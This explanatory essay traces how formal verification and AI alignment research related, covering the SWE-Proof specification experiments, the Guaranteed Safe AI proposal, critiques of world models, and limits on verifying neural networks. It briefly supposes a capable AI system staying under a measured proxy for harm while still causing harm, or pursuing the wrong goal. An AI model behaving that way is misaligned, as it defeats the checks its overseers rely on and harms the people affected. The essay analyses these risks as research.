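### When the model writes its own specification

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the question directly in *SWE-Proof*. They took 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python software and built a formal specification of the correct repair for each. They then gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help and judged its repairs with hidden tests.

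In one problem, a plotting program cut off the top of a histogram. The specification for the repair requires the frame to contain every point of the plot and each of its four sides to touch a point. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a frame a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification and leave the histogram too small to see.

| Help the model received | Problems solved |
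|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the repair | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. The model gained almost nothing from writing its own specification and proving its code against it. It nearly always managed to verify its repair against whatever it had written, so the proofs were not what held it back. Receiving a correct specification added about ten percentage points. Some of that gain came from the specification revealing which parts of the software to change, but knowing the location alone added only about three points.

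Ma and colleagues also asked the model to write specifications without attempting the repair, and had other language models look for faults in them. Only 56 percent passed. Most of those that failed left something out. Suppose a report says that dates are wrong both on the screen and in exported files, and the model correctly specifies how dates should look on the screen but omits the exported files. A program can meet that specification and still export the wrong dates. Alignment researchers had worried about this kind of incomplete list, though in a far more dangerous setting.

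In another of their results, however, writing and verifying its own specification did seem to help when the model had the location of the repair, raising its score from 88.2 percent to about 91 percent. This makes sense if its main weakness was in noticing everything a specification had to cover, since the location narrows where it has to look.

The experiment probably overstates how much correct specifications help in ordinary work. An AI system wrote these too, but it had already seen the correct repair and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications did not give the answer away, but a programmer facing a new bug cannot get a specification written with that knowledge. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, also describes correct ones as difficult to produce at scale.

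### Guaranteed safe AI

Software bugs are a modest test, because programmers usually recognize a correct repair. Researchers from both programs had meanwhile proposed using proof for AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has seventeen authors, including Russell, Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body whose Safeguarded AI program had similar aims.

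A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components, which correspond closely to the inputs of an ordinary proof:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, which is a more ambitious version of the environment model *E*;
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable, like Φ;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

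The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted society to choose the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation.

They did not treat specification as a single task that people either can or cannot do. They ranked eight approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

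| Level | What decides whether behavior is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges |
| 2 | Written rules in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Formulas in which neural networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formulas written by AI, every part of which people have checked |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety properties |
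| 7 | A complete description of everything people might want in any situation |

The car's minimum-distance rule belongs at level 3, and AI companies' written constitutions seem to belong at level 2. Yudkowsky's complaint about wishes is mostly about level 7. Two people can therefore appear to disagree about whether specification is possible even though both think level 3 is practical and level 7 is hopeless.

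Dalrymple and colleagues also insisted that it must be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely. Once a system meets such a requirement, like the car's minimum distance, it has nothing further to maximize, which removes some of the optimization pressure that makes an incomplete objective dangerous.

They acknowledged that this does not solve the whole problem. If designers limit a measurable proxy for harm, a system that plans well may stay under the limit and cause harm anyway. They also discussed learning specifications from people's behavior, but warned about ambiguity and sensitivity to assumptions, which Skalse and Abate, who co-wrote the paper, had studied.

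Their own examples show how quickly specifications become harder to write. For an AI system that translates a program from one language to another, the main specification is that the new program behave like the old one. This can be hard to state precisely, but the old program already defines most of the required behavior, much as Fermat supplied the statement of his theorem. For a household robot, the requirements include adapting to each person's needs and preventing harm to humans. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they pointed out that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

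Dalrymple and colleagues replied that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so this difficulty is not specific to their approach. They expected AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them, and finding situations where two candidate specifications conflict. The last seems the most promising, since a person can often judge a single situation more easily than a formula. The results of *SWE-Proof* suggest that in 2026 models still needed help noticing what a specification had left out, even for bugs in Python programs.

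### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a long critique of both proposals, thought the world model was an even bigger problem than the specification. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to a physical machine only as far as the symbols describe that machine. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for bugs, but this could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

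Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson answered that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulation would need measurements of the particular person's body, and nobody knows how to take them.

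*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, contains several answers to this kind of objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

after *n* steps. This is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly over a long plan. Somebody also has to justify the figure of 0.1 percent, and a proof cannot supply it.

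Another answer is that the model can allow for everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check every case. This method is sound, but it can restrict the system too much. The earlier car, for example, brakes at 5 meters per second squared and must stay 2 meters from any object. If the environment model allows a van to appear 5 meters ahead at any moment, the car can never travel faster than about 20 km/h. The proof would be valid on every street, but few people would buy a car that slow.

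Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one that works. Dickson added that AI capable of building such models might arrive too late for them to be used for protection.

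Some of the disagreement was about the word "guarantee". Dickson said he would have found the claims much more reasonable if researchers had promised only rough estimates of failure rates. Hatfield-Dodds had a similar complaint. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for a probability of failure, but it requires an upper bound on that probability, which is much stronger than a rough estimate. That bound still depends on the world model.

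A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked the most extravagant version of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires no simulation of a human body. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could try to prove that it never makes anything on the list. This narrower specification needs a much simpler world model, but it would let through a new virus that resembles nothing on the list. To stop that virus, someone would have to specify what makes a sequence dangerous.

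## Does the disagreement over specification explain why the two programs stayed apart?

The disagreement over specification only partly explains why the two programs stayed apart. Researchers in both thought specification was hard, so the programs cannot have stayed apart because one side thought it was easy. But the researchers were thinking about different systems, and specification is far harder for some systems than for others. The size of neural networks, separate funding and separate careers probably also helped keep the programs apart.

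### How much contact was there?

The two programs overlapped quite a lot, especially at the start. In 2015, Russell and colleagues listed verification and validity among both their short-term and long-term research priorities. The long-term priorities included proofs about systems that rewrite themselves. The researchers cited both the seL4 proof and several MIRI papers.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that issued the open letter, then paid for both kinds of research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, which came from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Three of the projects aimed to learn people's preferences from their behavior. Another, at MIRI, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. At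 least four others drew on formal methods:

- Alex Aiken proposed to build software that updates its beliefs when it gets new evidence, along with proofs that it obeys the laws of probability.
- Stefano Ermon wanted programs that reason about uncertainty to supply certificates of accuracy, "as in formal verification".
- André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University worked on verifying AI in machines such as cars and aircraft. The Future of Life Institute's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems* gives the recommended amount as $200,000.
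- One project set out to build toy agents that use proof software to reason about changing themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* also describes a program synthesis project that started from the complaint that synthesizers are "truthful rather than helpful". Someone who asks a synthesizer for a word that starts with *a* may get "a". The student whose sorting program returned an empty list had a similar problem.

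Some people worked in both fields. Daniel Dewey co-wrote the 2015 priorities paper, helped run the grants, and then became program officer for AI risk at Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 to the grants. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who had helped build a verified compiler, attended MIRI's April 2016 workshop on self-reference and formal verification. By 2019 he was at DeepMind, where he co-wrote a post on designing agents that avoid harmful side effects. Sadigh worked on verified AI and on learning rewards from people's choices, and Shah came to alignment from research on programming languages.

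### Two workshops in June 2016

Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for a workshop on whether machine learning systems that had performed well in the past would keep doing so on new inputs. The workshop took place in New York on June 23, and two of its six organizers worked at MIRI. Participants discussed, among other topics, how to guarantee that a learned system satisfies properties written in temporal logic, the language in which the car's minimum-distance rule is written.

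Four days later, a two-day event on the safety and control of AI began at Carnegie Mellon, with the White House co-sponsoring the second day. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organizers asked how AI researchers could collaborate with the "assurance community", people who specialize in showing that systems are safe. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers from both fields. Dario Amodei and FLI's Richard Mallah spoke on the first day. Speakers on the second included Jeannette Wing, who had co-written a survey of formal methods, and Kathleen Fisher, who had run a US military program on verified software.

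Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in response to the event's call for white papers. In the July 2016 version, they cited Amodei and colleagues' paper on accidents, which was then about ten days old, and described their own perspective as complementary to it.

### Signs of distance

Amodei and colleagues discussed the verification community in only four sentences, under "Related Efforts". They praised an "impressive and successful" project to verify the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that the community had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible". They had a similar complaint about MIRI, whose work they considered more philosophical than their own. So there were at least three groups in 2016, and the one working on current machine learning kept some distance from the other two.

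Reference lists give a rough measure of how separate the two programs were. The July 2016 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* has 55 references, of which three concern AI safety in general and none are to MIRI's work. Amodei and colleagues cited about 170 works, at least six of them on verification and closely related methods. Two papers are a small sample, and a short white paper will mostly cite its own field. A citation study of the two programs would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

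In 2021 Dougherty still described formal verification and AI as "two cultures of computer science". He thought researchers had not exactly neglected the area between them, but he saw a gap. Shah's career is an example of this gap. He said that comparing AI with programming had shaped many of his thoughts, but he did not find it very useful for working out solutions. He had not done any project that combined the two fields, despite what he called his "huge" advantage in doing so.

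Researchers in the two programs therefore knew about each other and sometimes met, but they seldom worked together. There are at least five possible explanations, and each one predicts something different:

| Possible main cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| They disagreed about specification | Verification researchers call specification easy, and the gap closes once the two sides agree |
| Neural networks were too large to verify | Alignment researchers give size as their reason, and contact grows as the tools improve |
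| They had different systems in view | Contact is closest where the systems are most alike |
| They had different venues, funders and careers | A shared funder or employer leads to joint work |
| They feared different failures | They want different safeguards even for the same system |

### Did anyone think specification was easy?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry listed formal specification as one of their five challenges in 2016, and Kohli later called it a more critical problem than verification.

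An attendee at the Carnegie Mellon event who worried about long-term risks from AI published detailed notes. According to the notes, many speakers raised the difficulty of finding good objective functions, and participants discussed inverse reinforcement learning at length as a way to give machines values. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, said somebody would have to tell self-driving cars how many deer a human is worth. He expected such cost functions to become more complicated as AI improved.

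Researchers on both sides had written about the difficulty of specification by 2016, which suggests that this agreement did not come too late to matter. The disagreement that seems to have faded later was about whether work on current systems would help with future ones. In the 2019 interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin recalled that two years earlier many people had told him that the short-term problems of machine learning were quite different from the long-term ones. Kohli said people were gradually realizing that many of the problems were shared.

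A narrower disagreement better explains why the two programs stayed apart. Both sides agreed that specification was hard, but verification researchers looked for requirements they could write down, such as a minimum distance, while alignment researchers kept working on ones that nobody could.

The alignment researchers Shah and Dougherty gave specification as a reason to doubt verification, and Christiano listed it as one of two obstacles. But they all wrote between 2018 and 2021, when the programs were already separate. Muehlhauser had raised the same problem in 2013 and still wanted proofs. Amodei and colleagues did not explain why they called verification "often not feasible", so they may have meant the size of the networks, the lack of a specification, or both.

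### How large a network could anyone verify?

Network size was a serious obstacle. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. They tested it on 45 networks for a drone version of the collision avoidance system that Amodei and colleagues had mentioned. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong right".

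Between its inputs and outputs, each network has six layers of 50 artificial neurons, or 300 in total. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the number of connections is

$$5 \times 50 \;+\; 5 \times (50 \times 50) \;+\; 50 \times 5 \;=\; 13{,}000$$

AlexNet, a network that became famous in 2012 for recognizing photographs, had about 60 million parameters, more than 4,000 times as many.

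Even 300 neurons are difficult to handle. Each one passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A proof that treated these two cases separately for every neuron would have to cover

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reluplex avoids most of this work by separating the two cases only where the proof requires it. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had handled.

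Checking every input is no better. Kohli told Wiblin that doing so even for a network that recognizes handwritten digits would exhaust the computing power in the universe. A standard image of a digit has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to check.

The aircraft networks also show that size was a separate problem from specification. Their inputs are physical quantities, so Katz and colleagues could write down sensible requirements, such as that the network should advise "strong right" if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The size of the network still limited what they could prove. Solving specification in 2017 would not have made it possible to verify a large image classifier, let alone a more capable system.

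But network size does not explain why MIRI and the Berkeley group stayed apart. MIRI's 2014 agenda was mostly about idealized agents, not trained networks. The Berkeley group could make progress without verifying a whole network, since Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia could search for a car's failures using simple stand-ins for its network. Christiano and Shah agreed that computing power was not a clear obstruction.

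The prediction about timing is hard to check because verification tools improved after 2017, but the networks that alignment researchers cared about also grew. In 2024, ARC considered proofs about those networks unworkable, partly because of problems that better tools would not solve.

### Cars now or general agents later

The notes from Carnegie Mellon suggest that people there disagreed much more about superintelligence than about specification. The attendee found that almost everyone refused to take long-term AI safety seriously. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the "elephant in the room", and the audience was amused. Claire Le Goues, who worked on software bugs, wanted to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

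Mallah warned that even a slight mismatch with human values could have a very bad outcome. He got no questions in the panel discussion afterwards, and the attendee sensed that some listeners had dismissed him. Amodei took a middle position. He described long-term concerns as extreme versions of accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best way to prepare for them was to make current systems safe.

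These are the impressions of one attendee, who was disappointed by the audience. The attendee had spoken with only about a dozen people outside organizations concerned with existential risk, and admitted writing down more about superintelligence than about ordinary topics. Still, most of the notes describe what speakers said in public.

The pattern of contacts also fits the explanation that the choice of system mattered most. Amodei and colleagues wrote about machine learning without relying on superintelligence, so the Berkeley group should have been closer to them than to MIRI. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry of the Berkeley group did cite Amodei and colleagues almost immediately, and they did not cite MIRI at all.

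Kohli described much the same division at DeepMind. His team worked on problems "which are happening today", while the AGI safety team worked on very hard problems that he expected in a few years. The two teams worked "very, very closely", but they may not have shared their outside contacts. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied long-term risks, was supposed to meet regularly with DeepMind. As far as Shah knew, these meetings were with the AGI safety team, so Kohli probably did not attend.

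The choice of system matters so much because it determines how useful a proof is. Suppose a specification has a chance *q* of being wrong in a way that matters, and a system has a chance *v* of violating a correct specification. The chance of failure is

$$q + (1 - q)\,v$$

A perfect proof removes the second term and leaves *q*. With some invented numbers:

| System | *q* | *v* | Failure without a proof | Failure with a proof |
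|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that must keep its distance | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 1% |
| Assistant that can do almost anything | 50% | 10% | 55% | 50% |

The proof removes about nine tenths of the car's risk but only about one tenth of the assistant's. Two researchers could agree on every number in this table and still make opposite decisions about whether to work on proofs, because one studies cars and the other studies assistants.

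Specification therefore explains part of the separation, but because the two sides cared about different systems rather than because they had different beliefs about it. Specification was hard for the systems that alignment researchers cared about and manageable for many that verification researchers cared about.

This explanation also has a weakness. The 2015 priorities paper included verification in both short-term and long-term research, so researchers interested in future systems could still work on it. MIRI's workshop with experts in proof software is another example of long-term research that used formal methods.

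### Money, venues and careers

The two programs had different funders. The Berkeley group's 2016 paper acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation, a US defense fellowship, and a research center supported by the military and the semiconductor industry. MIRI depended on private donations.

Lack of funding does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since FLI's grants supported both kinds of research from 2015. The grants did lead to some contact, including at the New York workshop, where participants discussed temporal logic. But most of the published work stayed in its own field. Platzer and a co-author published a paper on proof certificates at a conference on certified programs. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared at a machine learning conference, and MIRI released its research on logical uncertainty as a working paper. All three are on FLI's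 list of results, and no two have an author in common.

This is not a very fair test, because the grants lasted up to three years and FLI paid for separate projects instead of requiring teams to work together. The 37 teams shared $7 million, an average of less than $200,000 each, which is not much for building a new field. Public money later reached a wider range of verification work. For example, one of the NSF grants for safe AI supports a project to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences.

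Career choices are a more plausible influence. In 2020 the career-advice group 80,000 Hours suggested that expertise in proof assistants might be valuable for AI safety, but said it had not looked into the subject much. The commenter on Dougherty's post who favored direct work on alignment had already moved into it, as had Shah, and Kumar made a similar move.

This kind of advice can keep the fields apart, because if people who know both always leave one for the other, few remain to combine them. But the advice assumes that verification would help less, so these career choices may be a result of the separation as much as a cause. Shah had the right training but chose other projects because he did not think combining the fields would lead to solutions.

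The Carnegie Mellon notes contain some evidence that reputation also mattered. After talking to people there, the attendee concluded that Amodei and colleagues had presented largely the same ideas as MIRI in somewhat different language, and that mainstream AI researchers had received their paper better. If so, the reception of these ideas depended partly on who presented them. But Amodei and colleagues had also connected the ideas to existing machine learning systems, and that may be why they were more convincing.

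### Which failures did they fear?

Verification researchers mostly worried that a system would violate its requirements, while alignment researchers often worried that it would successfully pursue the wrong goal.

People at Carnegie Mellon also feared that accidents would turn the public against AI. Moore warned that a single accident could make people overlook hundreds of lives that AI had saved, and that research might then stop. Andrew Grotto, a White House official, compared such a backlash to the public reaction against genetically modified crops in Europe. Someone with this fear would want to prevent visible accidents soon, and would have less reason to study how a future system's goals might go wrong.

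But the two programs' concerns overlapped. Amodei and colleagues also worried about distributional shift, which can cause accidents even if the objective is right, and they borrowed ideas from software engineering and formal methods to address it. They pointed out that most learned systems come with an implicit contract that they work only if the data in use resembles the training data. This condition is hard to check and rarely holds, so they wanted systems with weaker and clearer conditions.

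They suggested two methods for building such systems, both of which verification researchers would have found familiar. In *reachability analysis*, engineers let a system pursue its goal only as long as a known, cautious controller could still bring it back to a safe region. In *model repair*, engineers alter a trained model until it satisfies a given safety property.

So the two sides sometimes chose the same tools when they feared the same failure, and wanted different safeguards when they feared different ones, as this explanation predicts. But it is hard to separate from the explanation about specification, because a system that successfully pursues the wrong goal has a bad specification. The difference is one of priority, since a researcher can believe that specifications are often wrong and still decide that violations of good specifications cause more harm today.

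### What people said and what anyone can show

Most of the reasons people gave came from the alignment side. Amodei and colleagues mentioned feasibility, Shah mentioned usefulness, and Dougherty weighed the likely effect of a career. Verification researchers seldom explained why they did not work on alignment, perhaps because nobody asked them. There is also no sign that anyone proposed a collaboration and then abandoned it because they disagreed about specification.

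Stated reasons are useful evidence, but people sometimes come up with them after making a choice. Shah probably knew why he had avoided projects in both fields, but his explanation is much weaker evidence about the choices of a formal methods researcher who had never heard of MIRI.

DeepMind's two safety teams come fairly close to a controlled comparison. They had the same employer, and Kohli thought their problems, including specification, were fundamentally similar. They still divided the work by how soon they expected the problems to arise. This supports the explanation that the two programs stayed apart because they dealt with different systems, although a company may also divide its staff for convenience, and these teams were not estranged.

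People from the two programs worked separately in 2016, but by 2024 Russell, Seshia and Tegmark were writing the proposal for guaranteed safe AI together. Specification was still unsolved, so its difficulty cannot be the only reason the two programs had stayed apart.

General-purpose assistants were largely a thought experiment in 2016, but companies were selling them by 2024, so a verification researcher could take them seriously without making predictions about the distant future. By then, a British public agency was also funding work with similar aims, researchers had begun to hope that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and language models had made specification somewhat easier by responding to requirements in plain English. Because all of this changed within the same few years, the comparison cannot show which change brought the researchers together.
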